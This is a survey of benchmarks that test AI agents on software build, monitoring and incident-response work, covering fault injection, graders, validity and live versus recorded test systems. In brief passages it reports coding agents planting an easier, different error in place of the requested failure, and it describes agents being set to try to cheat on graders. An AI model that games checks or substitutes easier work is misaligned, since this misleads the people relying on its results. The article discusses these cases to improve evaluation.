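# Benchmarks for AI agents across software development and operations: how they work, what they find and what they miss

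## The software delivery cycle and the benchmarks built on it

Benchmarks for AI agents in software development and operations are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to measure how well an agent can build software, keep it running and repair it when it fails. An agent here is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a command line. Until 2024, the best-known benchmarks covered only writing code. Many newer ones give the agent a running application with a fault, and the agent has to find the cause and, in most cases, fix the fault.

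The DevOps cycle (from "development" and "operations") is the loop of writing, building, testing, deploying, monitoring and repairing software. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the part of the cycle that keeps a running service available, including responding on call when something breaks.

### One change to a web shop

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants product recommendations to load faster. The shop's software consists of about twenty microservices, small programs that each do one job, such as managing the cart or processing payments, and call one another over a network. The developer has the recommendation service use a cache, which keeps recent results in memory so they don't have to be computed again. By mistake, the patch (the set of changed lines) includes no code to remove old entries from the cache.

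The next step is the build. A build tool compiles the code, fetches the outside libraries it depends on, and packs the result into a container image, a file that holds the program with everything it needs to run. The build itself can fail, for instance when two libraries need incompatible versions of a third. In most companies, a server runs the build and a set of automated tests on every change, a practice called continuous integration. The cache passes these tests because each lasts only a few seconds and the cache takes hours to fill. Defects like this are common enough that *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for on-call work, deliberately includes them as plausible patches that pass the service's own tests.

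The shop then deploys the new version to its Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts the containers, restarts those that crash and connects them to one another. Kubernetes runs containers in small units called pods, and it replaces the old recommendation pods with new ones.

From then on the developer depends on telemetry, the data that a running system emits. It comes as metrics (numbers over time, such as memory use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of a single request through the services). Automatic rules check this data and send an alert when a value crosses a limit. By evening the recommendation service has used up its memory. Kubernetes kills the pod and restarts it, some requests fail in the meantime, and an alert goes off. The alert may well name the wrong service. In one test in *ITBench* (Jha, Arora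 and colleagues, 2025), run on a demonstration web shop, a cache failure can set off an alert about the advertising service's error rate.

An incident is a disruption that needs a response, usually from the engineer on call. She has to work out whether the alerts amount to an incident, which of them belong together and what changed recently. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from the study of dependable systems: a fault is the underlying defect, an error is the abnormal behaviour it causes inside the system, and a failure is what users eventually see. In the shop, the fault is the missing clean-up of the cache, the error is the climbing memory use, and the failure is a page that does not load. The root cause of an incident is the fault that starts this chain. The engineer also has to ignore noise, meaning harmless, passing disturbances such as an unrelated pod that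 crashes and recovers by itself.

She could restart the recommendation service, which empties the cache and silences the alert for a few hours. This is mitigation, which means restoring service whether or not the fault is still there. A repair removes the fault, so the service stays healthy. She can remove it by rolling back, which means redeploying the version from before the change, or by fixing forward with a corrected patch. After a rollback, the developer still has to correct the code before releasing the cache again.

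A large share of incidents begin with a change like this one. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents.

### Agents, harnesses and the parts of a benchmark

Jha and colleagues formalize the work of an on-call agent as a loop. At step $t$ the system is in some state $s_t$. The agent sees only an observation of it, $o_t = h(s_t)$, such as the output of a log search. It chooses an action based on that observation and the history of earlier observations and actions, $a_t = f(o_t \mid \bar{o}_{t-1}, \bar{a}_{t-1})$, and the action moves the system to a new state, $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)$. The run ends when the agent chooses to stop, and it succeeds if the final state matches the goal. The agent has to use some actions to gather information, because no single observation shows the whole system, and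 a careless action can make the next state worse. Some benchmarks supply only recorded telemetry or system state, so the agent cannot change the system and this risk does not arise.

The web page for Microsoft's *AIOpsLab*, a framework for testing agents on cloud operations, shows one turn of the loop. The agent decides to check the logs of a service that assembles posts in a small social network. The logs show that the user service refused a connection on port 9090. Since the user service's pod is running, the agent infers a network problem or a misconfiguration.

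A harness, the software around the language model, runs these commands. It also gives the model tools and controls how much of the earlier output stays in its context, the text that the model can take into account at once. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for managing servers and clusters, therefore tests the harness and model as a pair and fixes the version of both. In *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the same model's success rate on build tasks ranged from under 6% to about 52% across four harnesses. A reported score is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness as well as the model.

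Authors divide up their benchmarks differently, but four parts recur: a task, a test system, a grader and a score. One problem in SREGym shows all four.

- The task is to diagnose and mitigate a failure in a social-network application. The agent does not know that the user service has a wrong network port in its configuration.
- The test system is the application itself, running on Kubernetes under simulated user traffic. The agent can query its metrics, logs and traces, and can issue Kubernetes commands that change it. A running application that responds to the agent in this way is a live system.
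- The grader decides whether the run passed. In SREGym the agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a second language model compares with the known root cause. After the agent has tried to restore the service, a program checks the state of the system. Papers also use the words oracle, verifier and evaluator for this part.
- The score turns many such verdicts into a number. Most often this is pass@1, the chance that a single run passes. Gao and colleagues instead give partial credit for each check that a run satisfies, and Tian and colleagues add up progress on about sixty faults in one long run.

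### From code fixes to running systems

SWE-bench, released in October 2023 and presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024, set the pattern for testing agents on real software projects. Each task gives the agent a Python project and the text of an issue from the code-hosting site GitHub, and asks for a patch that makes failing tests pass. Scores rose quickly. The coding agent Devin solved about 14% of the tasks in March 2024, and Tang and colleagues later cited 70.4% for another agent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, human-checked selection. But no customers are using the software during these tasks, and the agent never sees what its patch does after release.

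*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests of operations work as static, text-based question answering. Its benchmark deploys a live application, breaks something in it and poses four kinds of problem: detecting the fault, locating it, classifying its cause and mitigating it. ITBench, from IBM and the University of Illinois, followed in February 2025. Of its 94 initial scenarios, 42 concern SRE and draw on incidents in IBM's own products, 50 concern security and compliance, and two concern cloud spending. A later offshoot, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, tests only diagnosis, using stored snapshots of incidents.

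DevOps-Gym, from January 2026, combined coding and operations tasks in one benchmark. Tang and colleagues argued that no existing benchmark followed real projects through the whole cycle. They collected tasks in Java and Go for four stages of the cycle: building, monitoring, fixing issues and writing tests. A small additional set chains all four stages, so an agent that cannot repair the build never reaches monitoring.

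The benchmarks of the following months responded to specific complaints about earlier ones. Clark and colleagues objected that most tests injected a single fault, usually in the application itself, into an otherwise quiet system. Their SREGym (May 2026) adds operating system and hardware faults, several faults at once, and noise. Gao and colleagues objected that a service can become reachable again even though its new configuration will not survive a restart, so their InfraBench (August) also checks durability and clean-up on some tasks. It includes work on virtual and physical machines as well as containers.

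SRE-Marathon (September) drops the incident description. A scheduler starts the agent every two minutes with only the alert history and the agent's own notes, while new faults keep arriving and about six are active at any time. Most earlier live tests ran on demonstration software, but *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) uses two open-source business applications that companies deploy and a chat system that the team built to resemble Slack.

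Fu and colleagues also provide a useful table comparing thirteen benchmarks, including their own, but it omits SRE-Marathon, which appeared at about the same time. It also lists DevOps-Gym as having no cases where the right response is to change nothing, although Tang and colleagues included healthy systems in its monitoring tasks to catch false alarms.

| Benchmark | Described by | Tasks | Stages covered | Can the agent change the system? |
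|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (2025) | Chen and colleagues | 48, later 100 | Detection, localisation, cause analysis, mitigation | Yes, live services |
| ITBench (2025) | Jha and colleagues | 94, later 102 | Diagnosis and mitigation; also compliance and cost control | Yes, live cluster in the SRE scenarios |
| ITBench-AA (2026) | Artificial Analysis | 59 | Diagnosis | No, recorded evidence |
| DevOps-Gym (January 2026) | Tang and colleagues | 704, plus 14 chained | Build and configuration, monitoring, issue fixing, test writing | Code and build files only; in monitoring tasks it observes and reports |
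| SREGym (May 2026) | Clark and colleagues | 90 | Diagnosis, mitigation | Yes, live cluster |
| InfraBench (August 2026) | Gao and colleagues | 12 | Deployment, recovery, correction of drifted settings | Yes, with full administrator rights |
| SRE-Marathon (September 2026) | Tian and colleagues | About 60 faults per run, from a catalogue of 700 | Grouping of alerts, localisation, repair | Yes, from restarts to source-code patches |
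| Incident-Arena (October 2026) | Fu and colleagues | 20 | Diagnosis and repair; only the repair counts | Yes, within narrow permissions |

Some of these counts are uncertain. ITBench reached 102 scenarios in the version that Jha and colleagues published in July 2025. Fu and colleagues count 48 for AIOpsLab, but Chen and colleagues gave 100 in a conference talk. Tang and colleagues give inconsistent counts. Their total of 704 tasks implies 30 monitoring tasks, but their overview lists 34. The overview also lists 18 chained tasks, while the introduction gives 14. Their monitoring results are close to multiples of 1/34, so they probably ran all 34 monitoring tasks.

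The amount of work in a task also varies from row to row. A DevOps-Gym task may be a single regression test for a bug that someone has already described, while one run of SRE-Marathon lasts a nominal 90 minutes. Incident-Arena has 20 tasks, but Fu and colleagues ran each one 150 times across ten models.

### From a passed test to a reliable agent

Jha and colleagues state that this work is meant to assess agents before companies deploy them in production. Companies have begun to use the results. According to Clark and colleagues, SREGym played a part in the releases of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0. Such uses rest on the inference that an agent that passes these tasks can be relied on in production. This inference has two steps, and either can fail even if the other holds.

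The first step is to infer from a passed test that the agent has the ability the test is named after. A test has construct validity if this inference is sound. In diagnosis, the way answers are graded can make it unsound. Some graders accept an answer only if it matches a fixed label, such as the name of the faulty service or a category of cause. Clark and colleagues found that agents often gave a correct diagnosis and still failed under such graders, because the labels were ambiguous and overlapped. In the case of the wrong port, "network problem" and "misconfiguration" are both true, but an answer key may contain only one of them. The score then partly measures agreement with the key, and agents look worse than they are. A grader can also be too lenient. One that only checked whether the web shop was answering requests would pass an agent that had restarted the leaking recommendation service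 and left the fault in place.

External validity concerns the second step, whether a result from the test also holds in production. A benchmark can grade every run correctly and still be a poor guide to other systems. Of the 20 tasks in Incident-Arena, 13 run on the Slack-like chat system, six on the business-management software ERPNext, and one on Saleor, which is software for online shops. Someone who runs a web shop and relies on the overall score would therefore be judging an agent mostly by how well it repairs a chat application. Fu and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to "these tasks and agent interfaces". Gao and colleagues similarly warn that their margins of error describe how much results vary across their own twelve tasks, not across infrastructure incidents in general.

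## How tasks are made from real failures and injected faults

Benchmark authors can reproduce a failure from a real project or deliberately break a working system. A reproduced failure comes with a fix that developers accepted, while an injected fault has a cause that the author knows exactly. Most operations benchmarks rely on injected faults. DevOps-Gym uses both methods, and its construction shows why real failures are hard to obtain.

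### Reproducing failures from real projects

Tang and colleagues read more than 1,000 GitHub issues from projects cited in industry reports on DevOps. They sorted the issues into types and used those types to choose the building and monitoring tasks.

Tang and colleagues collected broken builds using the method of an earlier project called BugSwarm. A continuous integration server keeps a log of every build, so a researcher can search the logs for a failed build followed by a successful one. The change between the two builds contains the developers' fix. The team kept the pairs in which the developers had fixed the build configuration. The agent receives the broken project, and the developers' change is the reference solution. Other build tasks ask for something new, such as switching a Java project's build tool from Maven to Gradle. Three experts wrote these tasks, modelling them on common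 production work.

A GitHub issue rarely includes every library version, setting and input needed to reproduce the failure. About 40% of the build issues that the team first selected took several rounds of work to reproduce consistently. Reproducing and validating one build or monitoring problem took an expert more than ten hours. The paper reports an "average human time" of 53 minutes for a build task and 21 minutes for a monitoring task, which may be the time needed to solve one.

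Coding agents gave useful hints but could not finish the reproduction. They tended to plant a different error that was easier to trigger. Anyone generating such tasks automatically would have to guard against this, because a task can appear to work but contain the wrong failure.

In the monitoring tasks, the agent watches a running application and reports which type of problem it has, if any. Tang and colleagues excluded crashes because an error log would reveal them. They chose gradual problems such as memory leaks, files that a program never closes, and slow database queries. In one example, a file server keeps every large download in memory, so the leak appears only when users request large files. Such a leak can take hours or days to exhaust a production server, but the experts designed the planted problems to appear within 5 to 15 minutes. Three senior engineers independently confirmed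 that the supplied tools could reveal each problem.

For issue fixing, the team took accepted code changes that resolved a GitHub issue and also changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each change and kept those that made failing tests pass. The test-writing tasks use the same 310 issues. They also dropped projects whose code the models seemed to have memorised.

The abstract describes the whole set as "real-world tasks", which is true of most of it. By the count in the paper's overview, experts made only 49 of the 708 tasks in the four separate stages. But those 49 make up 20 of the 54 build tasks and 29 of the 34 monitoring tasks, so more than half of the tasks in those two stages are synthetic. The monitoring score therefore gives very little information about how agents handle problems that real projects reported.

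The paper's task counts are also inconsistent for the build stage, where an appendix lists 48 tasks instead of 54. The scores don't settle which count is correct, because the agent Claude Code gets 51.85% on build tasks in the main results (28 of 54) but 58.33% in a later comparison (28 of 48). The detailed results for the chained tasks cover 14 tasks.

### Planting a defect or imitating a symptom

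Fault injection means deliberately introducing a failure into a system. Many benchmarks do this with tools from chaos engineering, the practice of disturbing a system to see whether it keeps working. Such a tool might drop a fifth of the network packets on their way to a shop's payment service. Payments fail, and the telemetry looks much as it would in a real incident, but nothing is wrong with the shop's code or configuration. The packet loss ends when the tool stops, and an agent can do little about it unless it finds the tool.

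Alternatively, the author can change the port number in the payment service's configuration. Payments fail again, but now the agent has a wrong value to find and correct, and the service stays healthy after the fix.

Clark and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for injecting symptoms rather than defects. By their account, all the faults in MicroRemed, which tests microservice repair, come from the tool Chaos Mesh. Cloud-OpsBench draws on a similar tool, Chaosblade, and six of the 36 SRE scenarios that they count in ITBench use a Chaos Mesh schedule. The criticism is strongest for tests of repair, because the only complete fix is to stop the injector, which has no counterpart in production. It matters less for Cloud-OpsBench, where agents only diagnose recorded system states, although the correct answer there is still a disturbance with no underlying defect.

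SREGym puts wrong values into application and Kubernetes settings, deploys faulty application code, and uses faulty versions of the programs that manage databases on the cluster. For lower-level faults, it uses eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, to make an application's requests to the operating system fail. Incident-Arena plants faults in the configuration before deployment, in the container image, or in the state of the running system.

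The line between defects and symptoms is less clear in practice. SREGym also includes killed processes and overloaded hardware, and one of its problems imitates a failing disk by returning errors when programs read files. The agent cannot repair the disk, but it could sensibly move the database to another machine, as an engineer might in production. A fault that the agent cannot remove can therefore be a fair test of mitigation if the system offers a way around it.

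SREGym uses the same machinery to produce noise. During a run, it randomly starts two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. It may restart an unrelated pod, delay some network traffic or take up a machine's processing power. The noise is scheduled separately from the problem, so researchers can run the same fault with and without it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that these disturbances don't imitate large swings in traffic, networks that fail for only some machines, or resources that run out gradually.

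Because fault injectors are reusable, benchmark developers can create many more tasks with little extra work. SREGym has 47 basic faults and 139 places to inject them, which gives 3,623 workable pairs of fault and target. This number exaggerates the variety, because 3,475 of the pairs come from applying the same 25 Kubernetes faults to every pod. The team has checked only its 90 selected problems from start to finish.

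### An overload that outlasts its trigger

Some failures occur only when several events happen in the right order. One SREGym problem creates a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. The problem combines three ingredients in a hotel-booking application made of microservices.

1. The configuration tells each service to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times.
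2. Simulated users send 3,000 requests a second, which leaves the application vulnerable to any slowdown.
3. A brief burst of other work then takes up processor time.

A simplified calculation shows why the overload persists. Suppose a service receives one call per user request and can normally process 4,000 calls a second, but the burst cuts this to 2,000. Calls still arrive at 3,000 a second, so the queue grows by 1,000 a second. After a tenth of a second it holds 100 calls, and a new call waits $100/2{,}000$ seconds, or 50 milliseconds. From then on, callers give up before they get an answer and send their calls again, while the service may still be working on the abandoned copies.

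When the burst ends, the service can again process 4,000 calls a second. But if every attempt times out, each request now produces one original call and 30 retries:

$$3{,}000 \times (1 + 30) = 93{,}000 \text{ calls a second}$$

The queue cannot drain, so calls keep timing out and the timeouts keep producing retries. In general, with $\lambda$ new requests a second, up to $r$ retries and a capacity of $\mu$ calls a second, this trap can exist when

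$$\lambda < \mu < \lambda(1+r).$$

Within that range, the same service can run normally or stay overloaded, depending on what has just happened to it. The figure of 93,000 is an upper limit, since some calls may succeed and some users may leave, but it is more than twenty times the assumed capacity.

The processor burst has already ended by the time an agent looks for it. The agent has to change the retry settings and, in most cases, restart the services to clear the queue. Clark and colleagues also describe a second condition in their metastable problems, such as a cap on processor use or memory, which produces no error message. They write that the agent must lift this limit as well as restart the application. Yet they report runs in which agents restored service by correcting the settings and restarting, apparently without changing the limit. That is plausible if the capped service can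 still handle the original 3,000 requests, but it means an agent can pass the mitigation check while leaving part of the planted weakness in place.

This problem includes a temporary disturbance like those chaos tools produce, but it also has a defect to repair. The burst must be timed to arrive while traffic is high. The grader also has to keep monitoring the service after the agent's fix, since an overloaded service may recover briefly and then fail again.

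### Code changes that pass their tests

Production faults often arrive with a software release, so an engineer can respond by rolling back. A test that only disturbs the network or kills pods has no release to roll back. Tian and colleagues therefore wrote code changes for SRE-Marathon that introduce a fault as a side effect of a plausible improvement.

Each fault in the benchmark is a new feature or clean-up, designed from a service's source code, that makes a wrong assumption about existing data or other services. One change adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects valid items that cost less than a dollar. In another, new code reads database rows by column name while the existing software still returns them by position. Each patch passes the service's unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and its lint checks, which scan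 code for common mistakes and poor style. The benchmark then deploys the patch through the normal release process.

Ordinary requests must reach the faulty code, and the team rejects a change that fails only on an input made up for the benchmark. To validate a fault, they run the application under its test workload and compare the five minutes before the change with the five minutes after it. A particular error message must appear only after the change, and the application must keep serving requests. The fault must also cause at least four server errors a minute, at least ten new error log entries a minute, or a service restart. For code changes, the team confirms that the running image contains the patch. For configuration changes, they restore the old setting and repeat the whole test.

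Of the 700 faults in the catalogue, 263 are faulty changes to code or configuration, written and checked in this way. Most of the others are either unsuitable deployment settings, such as too small a memory limit, or direct interventions, such as making a service unreachable.

These patches are more realistic than a killed pod, but the people who write them still know what they are hiding. Requiring the patches to pass existing tests also sets an uneven standard, since more obvious bugs can pass in a service with few tests. Requiring a clear error message makes the faults easier to notice than a bug that charges customers the wrong amount without raising an error.

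### Whose incidents set the mix

Benchmark designers also have to decide how often each type of fault appears. For SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues took the proportions from *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a study of severe incidents at a large cloud service. In slides summarising the study, Satarin (2023) says that the service was Microsoft Teams and that the study covered 152 incidents.

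| Category | Share of the Teams incidents | Faults in SRE-Marathon's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | 224 |
| Dependency failure | 16.4% | 65 |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | 13 |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | 143 |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | 203 |
| Database or network | 10.5% | 10 |
| Authentication failure | 4.6% | 42 |

The benchmark draws a category according to these shares, then picks a fault from it that suits the application. If an application has no faults in some category, the remaining shares grow in proportion. This keeps the catalogue's many configuration faults from dominating a run, but a category with few faults will still repeat them. Online Boutique, one of the three applications, has only one infrastructure fault. The category's adjusted share is almost 18%, so that fault would fill about ten of the roughly sixty places in a run.

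The Teams sample contains only high-severity incidents, and the researchers dropped about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem, the written analysis that a team produces afterwards. With only 152 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share caused by code bugs would run from about 20% to 34% even if the sample were random, and the authentication share is based on seven incidents. Satarin also notes that Microsoft already had tools that prevented many kinds of incident, so the study covers only what one company's tools did not prevent.

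Unlike the Teams study, the *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) finds that configuration errors caused the majority of outages at web, cloud and gaming services, at every level of impact. The two sources use different categories, and some of the archive's configuration errors might count as deployment errors in the Teams study. But configuration and deployment errors together make up only about 26% of the Teams total. The archive's analysis of causes leaves out Amazon Web Services, which gave a cause for just 2.1% of its events.

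The mix can change a score considerably. If an agent succeeds on a fraction $p_c$ of the faults in category $c$, and that category has share $w_c$, its overall success rate is

$$S = \sum_c w_c p_c.$$

A hypothetical agent that repairs 80% of configuration faults and 30% of all others would score about 36% with the Teams shares, but 55% at a company where half of all faults are configuration errors. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their mix follows a single provider's incidents from 2020 and 2021, though they know of no better public source. That mix probably resembles those at other companies only loosely. When a benchmark reports results by category, a company can apply its own shares, but this works only if each category has enough different faults to give a stable success rate.

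### Checking a task before admitting it

A planted fault may fail to appear, disappear by itself or be impossible to repair with the agent's permissions. Fu and colleagues therefore run two checks on every finished task. The grader must pass a run that applies the reference solution and fail a run that does nothing.

The reference solution shows that there is at least one way to fix the broken system and pass. If it fails, the task may be unsolvable or the grader may be wrong, and agents would lose points unfairly. The do-nothing run shows that the problem persists without intervention and that the grader detects it. This matters especially in Incident-Arena, because in 15 of its 20 tasks the fault emerges only after the system has started. Without this check, every agent would pass a task whose fault never appeared.

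Both checks cover only the correct fix and no action at all. A grader can pass them and still accept a wrong fix, such as merely restarting the leaking recommendation service. A grader built around one reference solution may also reject a different repair that works equally well. To find more of these flaws, task authors have to try plausible wrong answers and alternative correct ones. Fu and colleagues do some of this by having other agents try to cheat on each task.

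In their comparison of thirteen benchmarks, Fu and colleagues credit only their own with checking that each task fails before the fix and passes after it. They mark the others "no or not stated", which doesn't necessarily mean the checks were missing. Tang and colleagues confirmed for each of their issue-fixing tasks that the tests failed on the original code and passed after the developers' patch, which amounts to the same two checks. Tian and colleagues, whose work the comparison omits, verify that each fault appears after injection and that the system recovers once they undo it.

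The do-nothing check also excludes incidents in which waiting is the right response. Satarin lists the mitigation for 7.9% of the Teams incidents as "transient", which suggests that the problem passed by itself. An agent trained or chosen on tasks that always need an intervention may intervene when it shouldn't. DevOps-Gym partly corrects for this by including healthy systems in its monitoring tasks. So does ORCA-bench, a test of diagnosis on recorded telemetry, where Fu and colleagues count 195 cases without a fault among 1,079 tasks.

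### Failures that selection leaves out

A failure can become a benchmark task only if it can be reproduced on demand. This tends to exclude rare coincidences, such as two requests that collide only under a particular load, and incidents whose reports omit an essential detail. The 40% of build issues that needed repeated attempts did eventually fail consistently, but issues that never do are left out, however important they were to the people who reported them. Tang and colleagues also left out release automation and infrastructure management because these stages depend on outside systems that change, which makes tasks hard to create and grade.

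Speeding up a slow failure changes the task. If an author makes a leak fill a server's memory in ten minutes instead of three weeks, it produces a steep line on a graph, while the original might be hard to tell from the normal rise and fall of daily traffic. The change that caused the original leak may also be dozens of releases old, so rolling back the latest version would not help. Tian and colleagues concede that a fault validated alone within five minutes may behave differently when other faults are active, or may show itself only later.

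Some incidents have no single known cause. For the few monitoring tasks they took from GitHub, Tang and colleagues used only closed issues whose cause someone had found. SRE-Marathon injects each fault at a single service so that its origin is unambiguous. But in *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues analysed over 2,000 incidents at Microsoft's cloud platform Azure and concluded that a single root cause does not capture all the factors behind an incident. In the roughly 520 incidents examined in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), 68% of root causes involved several actors or complex automated workflows. In one of them, a developer's code change set off an automatic release, which updated the infrastructure and wrongly removed a critical access role. An answer key that named only the code change, the release process or the missing role would be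 partly right.

SREGym's multi-fault problems capture some of this complexity, because an agent has to work out how the faults interact. But the author planted all the faults and so has a complete list of them. An engineer investigating a new incident has no such list and may close it without finding the cause. Scoring whether an agent finds a known answer is much easier than scoring whether it recognises that the evidence is too weak to support an answer.

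Selection can also make a benchmark harder than ordinary work. Fu and colleagues designed their candidate tasks for Incident-Arena to target weaknesses in the strongest models, so an agent that passes 60% of the benchmark might resolve a larger share of a company's incidents. Routine failures, such as a full disk with a clear alert, may be common on call but rare in a benchmark meant to stay difficult.

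## The test system and the agent's access to it

A benchmark can present the same fault to an agent in different ways. If a payment service has the wrong port number, the agent may get stored logs from a cluster where this happened, or access to the cluster itself while it is still failing. The test system limits what the agent can do, and therefore which abilities a score can reflect.

| Test system | Benchmarks | What the agent can do | Main limits |
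|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded evidence | OpenRCA, OpenRCA 2.0, Cloud-OpsBench | Search stored telemetry or repeat stored queries | No new measurements and no repair |
| Single container | DevOps-Gym | Edit code, run builds and tests, watch one running program | No failures that spread between machines, no deployment |
| Live Kubernetes cluster | AIOpsLab, ITBench, SREGym, Incident-Arena | Query telemetry, change the running application and see the effect | Conditions vary between runs; no control of physical machines |
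| Virtual or physical machines | InfraBench | Reconfigure operating systems, storage, networks and power | Only 12 tasks so far |

### How a recording works

Tian and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that give the model recorded telemetry from those that have it investigate a fixed incident through simulated tools. OpenRCA (2025) is of the first kind. It contains 335 failures from three systems in real use, and the model has to find the cause in tens of gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark on tracing defects in data, even strong models solve well under half of the cases.

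OpenRCA labels only the cause of each failure. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenRCA 2.0* that this reduces the task to pattern matching. Their successor benchmark therefore also labels the steps by which the fault led to the symptom. They reconstruct those steps from known fault injections, so the method doesn't carry over directly to failures nobody planned.

In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to choose what to look at by calling imitation versions of twelve diagnostic tools, which return stored responses. To collect these responses, the researchers inject each fault into a live four-node cluster and confirm that it has the intended effect. A program then runs the real tools on everything in the cluster that they apply to, such as the logs of each service, and stores the responses. For Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 microservices,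 this produces an average of 1,708 responses per case, or about nine megabytes. A query that the program did not run in advance returns an error or an empty result.

### The dispute over recordings

The first of Wang and colleagues' two arguments for recordings is that they make agents' scores easier to compare. The same injected fault can be mild in one live run and severe in the next, depending on traffic, where Kubernetes places the pods and which requests are waiting for a retry. Two agents tested in separate live runs may therefore face different incidents, which makes the difference in their scores partly luck.

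A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two agents each attempt the same fault $n$ times. Let $v_a$ be the variance in a run's score that comes from the agent's own randomness, and $v_e$ the variance that comes from differences in how the fault appears. On a live system, the difference between the two average scores has variance

$$\frac{2(v_a + v_e)}{n}.$$

If both agents investigate the same recording, and its peculiarities affect them equally, the $v_e$ term drops out. When $v_a$ and $v_e$ are equal, a live test therefore needs twice as many runs as a recorded one for the same precision. But a recording may capture an unusually mild version of the fault. Every agent then gets that version, and repeating the test on the same recording won't reveal that the fault was unusually mild.

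The other argument is that live runs take a lot of work, since each needs a clean deployment, a warm-up period, a fresh injection, a check that the fault appeared and a reset afterwards. This work multiplies with the number of faults, agents and repeats, which probably helps explain why Cloud-OpsBench has 754 cases while SREGym has 90 and Incident-Arena has 20.

Clark and colleagues reply that a snapshot "reduces troubleshooting to log triage". They argue that a benchmark should measure the skills an engineer uses to form a hypothesis, test it on the system and watch the response. Noise and changing conditions are part of production, so removing them makes the test less realistic. A snapshot also rules out any test of mitigation.

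The agent in Cloud-OpsBench picks its own tools and targets, so "log triage" is too harsh a description of the benchmark. Clark and colleagues' own data also show that agents on SREGym's live system mostly read from it, with read-only Kubernetes commands making up between 60% and 72% of tool calls. A good recording could supply the output of many of these commands.

No recording could answer some of the remaining calls. About a fifth of the system-changing commands from OpenAI's coding agent Codex started temporary containers to test the network from inside the cluster. Agents also learn from failed repairs. Stratus, an agent built for SRE, could tell from a persisting failure that its first idea was wrong. In runs without noise, it made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

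A recording can also leave out a tool that an engineer would use. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the faults that Wang and colleagues had classed as easy, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which are slowdowns and network problems. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to pods that look healthy while symptoms spread across many services. But the twelve tools they gave the agent provide metrics only as alerts, which appear when a value crosses a threshold. An agent in SREGym can query the underlying numbers. Some of the failures may therefore come from the tools rather than the model's reasoning.

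Recordings are better than live systems for comparing how well models diagnose faults, because they give more precision for the same money. They provide no direct evidence about repair, which Wang and colleagues exclude from their scope, so testing repair calls for a live system. The two can also be used together, since Clark and colleagues point out that SREGym can generate recordings.

### One container and the missing stages

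DevOps-Gym uses a test system between a recording and a live cluster. Each task runs in an isolated container, so it is easy to repeat, but the agent can still act and see real results. In build tasks, the agent has a command line with build tools and package managers. In monitoring tasks, it can run standard commands that list processes, memory use and network connections, but it cannot see the source code or the script that triggers the problem. The agent monitors only one application in one container, so DevOps-Gym does not test failures that start in one service and appear in another.

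Tang and colleagues call DevOps-Gym the "first end-to-end benchmark" for core DevOps work and describe its four stages as a minimum viable pipeline. They leave out deployment pipelines and infrastructure management because these depend on outside systems that change.

This is a reasonable practical decision, but it weakens the claim to cover the whole cycle. In the web shop, an agent tested this way could build the new version, notice the memory leak, write a patch and add a regression test, but it would never release the patch to customers, roll back the faulty version or raise a memory limit on the cluster. Deployment errors and configuration bugs caused about a quarter of the severe Microsoft Teams incidents, and DevOps-Gym covers little deployment or configuration work beyond the build configuration. Its results apply to developing a program and observing it on one machine. The paper's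 conclusion makes a narrower claim than its opening, referring to "some core workflows".

Later benchmarks avoid part of the difficulty by starting a fresh cluster for every run and fixing the software versions. A cloud provider's own services are harder to control. Gao and colleagues plan tasks on the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon and Microsoft, where a failure may depend on the provider's network addresses or access rules, but none of InfraBench's 12 current tasks uses these services. They also note that SREGym's deployment instructions assume a cluster that the user manages. This is a considerable gap, because many companies rent managed clusters.

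### Demonstration and production applications

AIOpsLab and SREGym mostly run demonstration software on their live clusters, such as a small social network, a hotel-booking site and Train Ticket. These programs are free, easy to deploy and well understood, but no business depends on them. Fu and colleagues argue that it is therefore uncertain whether results transfer to real systems.

Incident-Arena uses two open-source applications, ERPNext and Saleor, chosen because they have stored data, background workers, queues, caches and user accounts. Such projects rarely come ready to run as production systems, so Incident-Arena adds starting data, monitoring and traffic from simulated customers.

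Most tasks run on the team's own chat system, which it modelled on the open-source program Mattermost, although the abstract says that each task "deploys a production application". The two applications that companies do deploy are small. ERPNext runs in ten pods and Saleor in five, compared with 35 for the chat system and 41 microservices in Train Ticket, a demonstration application.

Agents passed 38.2% of runs on both ERPNext and the chat system, and 34.0% on Saleor. These results show no sign that production software is harder in itself, but the comparison is weak because the faults differ between applications.

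### An hour in Incident-Arena

Each run begins on a new rented machine with eight virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. The machine starts a one-node Kubernetes cluster and deploys the application with its fault. A program then generates user traffic. Because the cluster has only one node, the test cannot include the loss of a machine or a broken connection between machines.

Once the services are ready, the benchmark installs the agent in its own pod and starts the timer. The instructions give only the minimum needed to begin. The agent can query metrics and logs through a read-only interface, so it cannot alter them. On the internet, it can reach only the model provider and sites that host software packages, which keeps it off GitHub, where it might find the application's code.

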